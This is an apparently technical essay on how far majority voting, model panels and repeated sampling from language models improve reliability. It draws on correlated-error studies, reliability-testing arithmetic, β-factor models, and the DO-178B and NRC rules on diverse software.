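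Picking models because they disagree is also risky. For any pair, the average error rate equals the share of questions on which both fail plus half the share on which exactly one fails, so weak models have more room to disagree. If errors are independent, exactly one of two models fails on 48% of questions when each is right 60% of the time, but on only 9.5% when each is right 95% of the time. Someone who selected for disagreement would choose the weaker pair. After Donghwan Kim accounted for accuracy, trios with fewer joint failures gained more from voting, but the association was modest.

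Panels of models that judge other models' answers have similar problems. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average error correlation of 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them worth about 3.5 independent ones. The dependence was stronger among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel made up of the best judge from each of seven model families was worth only 1.9 independent votes. The best single judge beat every method of combining the judges on three of four data sets.

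A small study, *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), found that a large Qwen judge's errors were more similar to a Gemma judge's than to a smaller Qwen judge's. Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher scores to models whose errors resembled their own, even after controlling for accuracy. A judge from a different model family can therefore make the same errors it is meant to catch.

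### Restating the question

In 1988, Paul Ammann and John Knight, one of the researchers behind the 1986 experiment, proposed another source of variety for programs, which they called data diversity. An engineer runs one program on several versions of an input that should all lead to the same answer, instead of running several programs on one input. A fault often affects only some inputs, so a restated input may avoid it.

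For example, a student's routine for checking whether three points lie on a line omits the 180-degree case, so it fails only when it measures the angle at the point between the other two. If a program runs the routine three times, measuring the angle at a different point each time, two of the three runs are right when the points lie on a line, so the majority vote is always right in that case.

This would not have corrected the circle fault in the AI-written programs. Reordering, shifting or rotating the points doesn't change the size of either the circumcircle or the smallest enclosing circle, so every run would make the same mistake.

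The equivalent for a language model is to paraphrase the question or rearrange its options. The model's answer probabilities vary with the wording, so a vote across wordings reduces the influence of a phrase that happens to suggest a wrong answer. Rearranging the options should reduce the effect of the preferences for particular letters that Ding found in the GPT-4.1 models. If a program rotates four options through all four positions, each option gets the favored letter once, so the preference no longer pushes the model toward the same wrong answer every time.

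Paraphrasing cannot supply a fact that the model lacks or correct a misconception that appears under every wording. In the study of financial questions that Bahuguna cites, models often gave the same wrong answer to most wordings of a question. A paraphrase can also accidentally change the problem, for instance by dropping a condition, and the resulting vote is then an answer to a different question.

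### Sending disputed questions to another model

Disagreement between samples can be useful even when voting on them isn't. In *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering*, Saluru (2026) ran Gemini 3.1 Pro three times on each of 172 multiple-choice questions about short videos. The answers varied even at temperature zero, apparently because of how the service processes video. A single call scored 78.54% and a vote among the three runs scored 77.38%, a difference of two questions. Voting didn't help, but the difference is too small to show that it does harm.

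The three runs disagreed on 31 questions. Saluru sent those to a second model, Claude Opus 4.8, and kept Gemini's answers to the rest. This raised the score to 82.03%, with six more correct answers than the single call. On a larger set of 1,001 questions, the runs disagreed on 207, and sending these to Claude raised accuracy to 68.43%, compared with 67.00% for the best Gemini run.

The invented population of easy, moderate and hard questions shows why this can work. With two possible answers, three samples disagree with probability 3θ(1 − θ), which is 6% on easy questions, 72% on moderate ones and 27% on hard ones. The program would send the questions on which they disagree, 11.6% of the total, to the second model. A vote among the three samples is wrong on 25% of the questions sent. If the second model is wrong on only 10% of those questions, the overall failure rate falls from 4.9% to 3.1%.

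Only the second model's accuracy on the disputed questions matters, so it doesn't have to be better overall. However, the three samples agree on the wrong answer for 2.0% of all questions, most of them hard. The program never sends those questions to the second model, so the program's failure rate can't fall below 2.0%.

Saluru reports no score for Claude alone on all the questions, so it isn't clear whether routing is better than using Claude throughout. The gain on the smaller set was fragile, since giving Claude 48 still images from each video instead of 24 lowered the score to 78.38%, about the same as a single Gemini call. But routing did better than pooling Claude's answer with Gemini's in a six-way vote, which scored only 80.33%. This may be because routing let Claude decide the disputed questions, while Gemini's samples could outvote it in the pooled vote.

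An earlier paper, *Large Language Model Cascades with Mixture of Thoughts Representations for Cost-efficient Reasoning* (2023), used disagreement between answers to decide when to pay for a stronger model. A cheaper model answers each question both by reasoning in words and by writing a program. In one version of the method, the system accepts the answer if the two agree and otherwise asks the stronger model. Varying the prompts is useful here if it reveals which answers are doubtful, even if it doesn't produce a better vote.

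### Where mixed groups win

The clearest success for a mixed group of models comes from mathematics. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had Qwen3-235B produce 12 candidate answers to each problem. Four models (Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5) then each solved the problem once without seeing the candidates, and their most common answer determined which candidate to return. This method was right on 72.6% of 674 olympiad problems, compared with 65.4% for a vote among Qwen's 12 candidates. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, it solved 17, while the vote among Qwen's candidates solved 11.

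Liu compares the panel with Qwen's own vote rather than with the panel's best member, so some of the gain could come from adding stronger models. Other results suggest that stronger models don't explain all of it. Liu compared groups of the same size and accuracy, and attributes the gain to less correlated errors. A group of four different models also did better than 32 samples from one model.

The gain may still differ in size on other systems, because some of the scores are surprisingly low. In Althoubi's experiments, Qwen3-235B's vote was right on only 33.3% of the GPQA science questions, less than half the score of the much smaller Qwen3-32B.

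Liu also derived a formula for how often a panel agrees on a wrong answer. It assumes that the models' chance of success varies between questions according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1. Let a be the models' average accuracy, ρ the correlation between their errors, and s the probability that a model that fails gives one particular wrong answer. With k = 1/ρ − 1, the probability that all M models give that wrong answer is

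sᴹ × ∏ [(1 − a)k + j] / (k + j),

where the product runs over j from 0 to M − 1 and is the probability that all M models fail. For example, four models that are each right 90% of the time, with a correlation of 0.4, all fail on 2.0% of questions. If their errors were independent, this would happen on only 0.01%. But if each failure has only a 50% chance of producing that particular wrong answer, all four give it on just 0.12% of questions.

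This helps explain why the panel did better in mathematics. Its members never all gave the same wrong answer to an AIME problem, where more wrong answers are possible. They did so on 3% of the science questions and 14% of the questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test with up to ten options. On MMLU-Pro, the panel gained only 2.4 points over Qwen's own vote.

The formula uses only average accuracy, but how evenly accuracy is spread across the group matters too. Voting suits models of similar accuracy that either get different questions wrong or give different wrong answers to the same question. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proposes building a group one model at a time, each time choosing the model that adds the most information to those already in it. A second-best model that fails on different questions can add more than a near copy of the best. The paper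 also shows that if the models' errors are equally correlated, adding more models eventually stops reducing the error rate.

Measuring whether models complement each other requires questions with known answers, and the same test can show that a single model is good enough. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, the best combination that replaced one model's verdicts with another's got 186 verdicts right. The smallest judge also got 186 right on its own, in 46 seconds.

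## What reliability can be claimed for a voted system

A developer also needs questions with known answers to support a claim about how often a voted system fails. The most reliable method is to run the whole system, including the voter, on new inputs and count the wrong results. Calculating the failure rate from single samples can give a badly wrong figure. In the invented population of easy, moderate and hard questions, the independence formula gives a failure rate of about 0.003% for a vote among eleven samples, but the true rate is 4.0%. A test of the voted system on 100 questions from this population would have a 98% chance of finding at least one failure.

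### How many inputs a test needs

If a system fails on a random input with probability p, it gets through n inputs without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To show that p is below some limit with 95% confidence, a tester chooses n so that a system exactly at the limit would pass only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3/p.

Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 inputs with no failures, and showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000.

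A system's failure rate has to be well below the limit for it to have a good chance of passing. A system that fails on average once in 2,000 inputs meets the 1-in-1,000 limit, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 inputs without a failure. For one that fails once in 10,000 inputs, the chance is 74%.

A longer test can allow some failures. The same claim needs about 4,700 inputs if the test allows one failure and 6,300 if it allows two. But the tester has to choose the length in advance. Suppose someone plans for 3,000 inputs, finds one failure and extends the test to 4,700. A system with a true failure rate of one in 1,000 then has two chances to pass, and passes nearly 8% of the time instead of 5%.

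The test inputs have to be independent random draws from the inputs the system will receive in use, so a test on contest problems supports a reliability claim only for contest problems. The answer key's error rate also has to be lower than the failure rate being claimed. If one official answer in 200 is wrong, a perfect system will appear to fail on about 15 of 3,000 inputs.

Running a system several times on each input is no substitute for testing it on more inputs. Suppose a system always fails on one input in 500. A test on 3,000 different inputs has only a 0.2% chance of including none of the failing inputs. A test that runs 100 inputs 30 times each also makes 3,000 runs, but it has an 82% chance of including none of them.

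The result applies only to the system tested. A new model, prompt or voting rule can change which inputs fail, so the developer has to test again. Choosing the best of several systems on the test questions also makes the winner look better than it is, so the developer has to do the final count on questions not used to make the choice.

### Measuring how samples fail together

Testing the whole system gives its failure rate but doesn't show whether more samples would help. To find out, a developer can draw m samples on each labeled input and count the k that fail. The average of k/m over all inputs estimates p, the mean failure rate of a single sample.

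The same counts show how often two samples fail together. There are m(m − 1) ways to pick a first and a second sample from the m, and both fail in k(k − 1) of them. On an input of difficulty θ, each pair fails with probability θ², so the average of

k(k − 1) / (m(m − 1))

over inputs is an unbiased estimate of E[θ²]. Squaring k/m instead would give too high an estimate, because it counts each failed sample as failing together with itself.

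Suppose a developer draws ten samples on each of 100 questions from the invented population and gets the counts below. The last column gives the share of trios of those ten samples in which at least two samples fail. When each question has two possible answers, a majority vote of three samples fails in exactly those trios.

| Failures out of 10 | Questions | Pairs in which both fail | Trios that lose the vote |
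|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 16 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 2 | 2.2% | 6.7% |
| 3 | 2 | 6.7% | 18.3% |
| 4 | 2 | 13.3% | 33.3% |
| 5 | 2 | 22.2% | 50.0% |
| 6 | 1 | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| 9 | 2 | 80.0% | 100% |
| Average over 100 questions | | 2.8% | 4.8% |

Of 1,000 samples, 68 failed, so the estimated failure rate p is 6.8%. If samples failed independently, both samples in a pair would fail 0.46% of the time, but here both fail 2.8% of the time. Subtracting p² from 2.8% and dividing by p(1 − p) gives an error correlation of 0.37, close to the true 0.39. The developer can also estimate the failure rate for a vote of three without running any votes. The estimate is 4.8%, and the true rate is 4.9%.

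The upper end of the distribution of k/m gives a rough estimate of the voting floor, the failure rate that remains however many samples vote. Three questions have more than five failures out of ten, which suggests a floor of about 3%. The true floor is 2%, because the question with six failures is a moderate one with a θ of 0.4. Such a question produces six or more failures out of ten about 17% of the time. Drawing another 100 samples on it would very probably correct this error, since a question with this θ fails on more than half of 100 samples only about 2% of the time.

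Taking more samples per question can't make up for testing only 100 questions. Even if the developer knew that exactly two of them were hard, the share of hard questions in the whole population could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 7%.

When a question has many possible answers, the developer should also record which wrong answers the samples give. If six of ten samples are wrong but all six give different answers, the four correct samples still win a plurality vote.

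### Dividing a budget between inputs and repeats

A developer with a fixed number of model calls has to choose between asking more questions and taking more samples per question. *Estimating the Self-Consistency of LLMs* (Nowak, 2025) works out how to divide the calls for a related problem: estimating how often a new answer to a yes-or-no question would differ from the model's most likely answer. If the model answers yes with probability q, this happens with probability min{q, 1 − q}.

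With M prompts and R repeats of each, Nowak proves that the expected squared error of the estimate is at most

1/(8M) + 1/(πR) + 1/(2MR).

The first term comes from the random choice of prompts, and the second from a bias that more prompts can't remove. For example, if a model answers yes half the time, a new answer differs from any reference answer 50% of the time. But an estimate from two repeats is 0% when they agree and 50% when they differ. Each happens half the time, so the estimate averages only 25%.

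For B calls, the bound is smallest with √(πB/8) prompts and √(8B/π) repeats per prompt. For 10,000 calls, that is about 63 prompts with about 160 repeats each.

This division is the wrong one for measuring a failure rate. Nowak's quantity can be calculated without an answer key, and a model that always gives the same wrong answer scores zero. In the invented population, with two possible answers, this quantity is 5.2% while the failure rate is 6.8%, because on hard questions the model departs from its usual wrong answer only 10% of the time.

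The average of k/m has no such bias. With N inputs and m samples on each, its variance is

(Var(θ) + E[θ(1 − θ)]/m) / N.

For a fixed number of calls, the typical error is smallest with one sample per input. In the invented population, it is 0.8 percentage points for 1,000 calls on 1,000 different questions, compared with 1.7 points for ten calls on each of 100 questions.

The choice is different if calls are cheap and labeled questions are scarce. With only 100 questions, taking ten samples of each instead of one reduces the typical error from 2.5 points to 1.7, and unlimited samples would reduce it only to 1.6. Estimating E[θ²] takes at least two samples per input, so it is sensible to repeat some questions and spend the other calls on new ones. The repeats have to be fresh draws, because a service that returns a stored answer would make the samples look more dependent than they are.

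### Failure rates too low to test

Aircraft controls and other life-critical systems have to meet much stricter targets. Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, put the usual requirement at a failure probability between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ for a mission of one to ten hours. They argued that no practical amount of testing can show that software meets this requirement, and that using several versions doesn't avoid the problem.

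They calculated how long it would take to test a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over ten hours. Its mean time to failure is about 10¹⁰ hours, so the test would take the following times, on average, to produce one failure.

| Copies under test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

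One failure is too little evidence for a reliable conclusion. With conventional error limits, the test would have to run until a third failure, which would take 342 years even with 10,000 copies.

Engineers had hoped to shorten the test by repairing each fault as they found it and extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this on published data for six programs. One program's failure rate had fallen from 98% of inputs to 0.08% over six successive versions. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove about 17 faults to bring the rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour, even for a slow system that handles one input per minute. Finding the last fault would take 22 billion test cases, or 42 years of testing at a thousand times the operating speed.

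Independence seems to offer a shortcut. Suppose three versions run once a second, each fails with probability 10⁻⁶ per run, and the system fails when two or more versions do. If the versions fail independently, the probability of a system failure within an hour is about

3 × (10⁻⁶)² × 3,600 ≈ 10⁻⁸.

A tester could measure the individual rate of 10⁻⁶ in a reasonable time, then use the formula to calculate the system's failure probability. Butler and Finelli put that probability anywhere from zero to about 1% if the versions don't fail independently. The upper end should be nearer 0.5%, because the system fails only when at least two versions fail. With either figure, nearly all of the claimed reliability comes from assuming independence.

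Testing the assumption that versions fail independently is as hard as testing the system, because the system fails at least as often as any given pair of versions fails together. If the target is 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, each pair must fail together less than once in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli saw no way to rewrite the formula for system failure so that these joint failure rates disappear or become negligible.

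A long test can wrongly suggest that versions fail independently. Suppose three versions each fail with probability 10⁻⁵ per hour, and coincident failures occur at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. A 100-year test would have about a 92% chance of finding no coincident failure. Someone who took that result as evidence of independence would calculate a system failure rate of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, which is more than 300 times too low.

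An experiment like Knight and Leveson's can refute independence when programs fail often enough for researchers to count the failures, but no experiment can confirm it for extremely reliable systems. A more sophisticated model of coincident failures has the same limitation, because researchers would have to fit it to programs that fail often enough to study and then trust it for programs that hardly ever fail.

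The same reasoning applies to the million-step puzzle, where the formula gives an error rate of one in a billion per step for a lead of three votes. One error-free run shows, at 95% confidence, only that the average rate is below about three in a million. At that rate, a second run would have a 5% chance of finishing without an error. The one-in-a-billion figure may well be correct, but it depends on the formula's assumption that every step is equally difficult.

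### Allowing for a share of common failures

Engineers who can't measure joint failures directly often assume that a fixed share of each component's failures affects all the components at once. This share is the β-factor that Littlewood discussed. If each component fails with probability p, and a share β of those failures is common to both members of a pair, the pair fails with probability of about

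βp + ((1 − β)p)².

With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, common failures contribute 0.001 and separate failures 0.000081, for a total of about 0.0011, compared with 0.0001 under independence. Adding a third component that also has to fail reduces the contribution from separate failures to almost nothing but leaves the 0.001 unchanged, so improving the system further requires reducing β or p.

The international safety standard IEC 61508 includes a method for choosing β. According to *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation*, by Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, an engineer answers 37 questions about eight kinds of defense against common failures, and the scores add up to a value for β. The IEC (2010) guidance presents the method as one for hardware-related common-cause failures, and the IEC (2025) draft revision also describes its β-factor methods in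 terms of hardware. A checklist score for hardware does not measure how often two samples from a language model share a misconception, so a developer would have to estimate β from labeled questions.

Even a measured β can mispredict how often a vote fails. In the invented population, two samples fail together 2.9% of the time, which corresponds to a β of about 0.41. With that β, the predicted failure rate for a vote of three is 3.2%, but the true rate is 4.9%. The β-factor model assumes that a failure either affects every sample or occurs independently, and failures on moderate questions fit neither category. Each sample fails on these questions 40% of the time, which is often enough for two of three to fail together, though all three usually don't.

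With unlimited samples, the β-factor model instead overestimates the failure rate, predicting 2.8% when the true floor is 2.0%. The β-factor is useful as a quick warning against multiplying failure rates, but the counts of k give a better prediction for any vote no larger than m.

### What aviation and nuclear rules accept

Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants have had to decide how much credit to give to separately developed programs. The main guidance on aviation software is DO-178C. Its predecessor, DO-178B, which RTCA issued in 1992, is still relevant because EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178* includes guidance on using existing DO-178B processes to develop new software.

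DO-178B assigns software to one of five levels according to the harm it could do. Level A is for software whose misbehavior could prevent continued safe flight and landing, and Level E is for software that has no effect on safety. A higher level requires more work to show that the software is correct. But DO-178B states that developing software to a level doesn't imply a failure rate, so safety analysts can't use the level in a calculation as they would a hardware failure rate.

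DO-178B calls N-version programming "multiple-version dissimilar software". It warns that the degree of protection is "not usually measurable", so developers usually add dissimilar versions as extra protection after the software has met the normal verification objectives for its level. They may reduce the verification of individual versions if they can show that the resulting risk of losing the function is acceptable. This is far more cautious than the early hope that voting would let each version be tested less.

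The credit is a lower level for some components. If a dangerous failure requires more than one version to malfunction, at least one version keeps the level for the most severe outcome. The others can take the level that matches the harm from losing the function.

Pothon (2015), in *Dissimilar tools*, summarizes a related rule from ARP4754A, a guideline for developing aircraft systems. If a function's failure would be catastrophic, a single component needs Level A. With several independent components, a developer can keep one at Level A and lower the others, though not below Level C, or develop two at Level B. The rule sets these levels without multiplying the components' failure rates. A component may need a higher level if the effects it could cause on its own are severe enough.

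Pothon writes mainly about the tools developers use to write and check aircraft software, and he has a strict test for whether two tools are dissimilar. They can't share components such as libraries, and two tools written in the same programming language might not qualify because they depend on the same compiler. He presents this as his own view, after an industry forum failed to agree. Samples from one language model share all their weights, so they would clearly fail his test.

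The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) treats the problem as common-cause failure, in which a hidden design defect disables several redundant parts at once. The NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), which guides staff reviews of digital control systems for nuclear plants, warns that traditional design analysis can't predict how likely such failures are. Applicants instead have to assess what would happen if one occurred and show that the failure can be prevented, that the plant can cope with it, or that the risk can be treated as insignificant.

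Diversity can remove a particular common-cause failure from further consideration, but only if the system meets demanding requirements. Each diverse part must be able to perform the safety function alone. The parts must not share memory, power supplies or other resources whose failure could disable the function, or maintenance tools whose failure could affect all of them. Each part must also be reliable under the conditions in which the plant needs it, and the operator must check regularly that it still works.

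Testing can also remove a failure from consideration, but only for very simple systems. The tests must cover every possible combination and sequence of inputs, every path through the logic and every change of operating mode. A language model that accepts ordinary text has too many possible inputs to test them all.

The NRC mentions a published method for scoring a system's diversity, but cautions that nobody has benchmarked it and that an applicant shouldn't rely on it alone. Like DO-178B, the NRC's guidance allows credit for diversity but provides no formula for calculating a failure rate from the number of versions.

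### Stopping when the answers disagree

A system that may stop when its versions disagree supports a stronger reliability claim than one that must always answer. The first only has to detect errors, while the second has to mask them by producing the correct output even when a version fails.

The Airbus A310's flap control and the Swedish railway signals each run two programs and check whether they disagree. When they do, the signals turn red and, as Knight and Leveson explain, the aircraft's crew can use backup procedures to continue flying and land safely. Each system is dangerous only if its two programs make compatible mistakes.

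Bishop compares a pair that stops on disagreement with a trio that takes a vote, on the pessimistic assumption that all faulty versions fail in the same way. If each version has a 90% chance of being free of faults, the pair has a 1% chance of being unsafe and the trio 2.8%. The pair is safer because it is unsafe only if both versions are faulty, whereas any two faulty versions in the trio can outvote the third. However, 18% of pairs contain exactly one faulty version and may stop unnecessarily.

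Designers can limit the harm from a shutdown by having another system take over. Bishop describes an Airbus flight controller in which one computer monitors another that runs different software. If they disagree, the pair shuts down and another pair, with a different mix of programs, takes over. Canada's CANDU reactors avoid voting by having two different computer systems trigger separate shutdown mechanisms.

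Anyone sampling from a language model has the same choice. The table compares several rules on the invented population, where each question has two possible answers.

| Rule | No answer | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sample | 0% | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| Majority of three | 0% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Two out of two agree | 7.7% | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| Three out of three agree | 11.6% | 2.0% | 2.2% |
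| Nine out of ten agree | 9.6% | 1.5% | 1.6% |
| Ten out of ten agree | 25.7% | 0.7% | 0.9% |

If all three samples must agree, the system gives no answer when only two do. A majority vote would have been right in three out of four of those cases, so withholding the answer is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than three times as much harm as a correct answer does good, counting no answer as zero.

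Requiring at least nine out of ten sampled answers to agree leaves fewer questions unanswered and gives fewer wrong answers. It allows for an occasional slip on an easy question. A rule that requires all ten to agree rejects so many easy questions that they make up nearly two thirds of those it leaves unanswered.

These rules can reduce wrong answers below the 2% voting floor because each sample still has a 10% chance of being right on hard questions, so the samples don't always agree on a wrong answer. If the model gave the same wrong answer every time on those questions, no agreement rule would catch the errors. Ding found that agreement among GPT-4.1's samples was only a weak sign of a correct answer on graduate-level science questions, which suggests that real systems may gain much less than the table implies.

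Stopping also has to be safe. DO-178B notes that comparing versions makes a system more likely to lose its function, because the comparison can react to brief differences as well as real errors. The NRC warns that a safety system acting at the wrong time can be worse than one that doesn't act. For example, if an emergency cooling system starts only partly but reports success, operators may take longer to correct the problem than if it hadn't started at all.

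A reliability claim for a system that can withhold an answer must therefore state both how often it gives no answer and how often its answers are wrong. The 3,000-input rule applies only to the answers it gives. If the system leaves 11.6% of questions unanswered, a tester needs about 3,400 questions to get 3,000 answers, and all 3,000 must be right to support a claim of less than one error in 1,000 answers.
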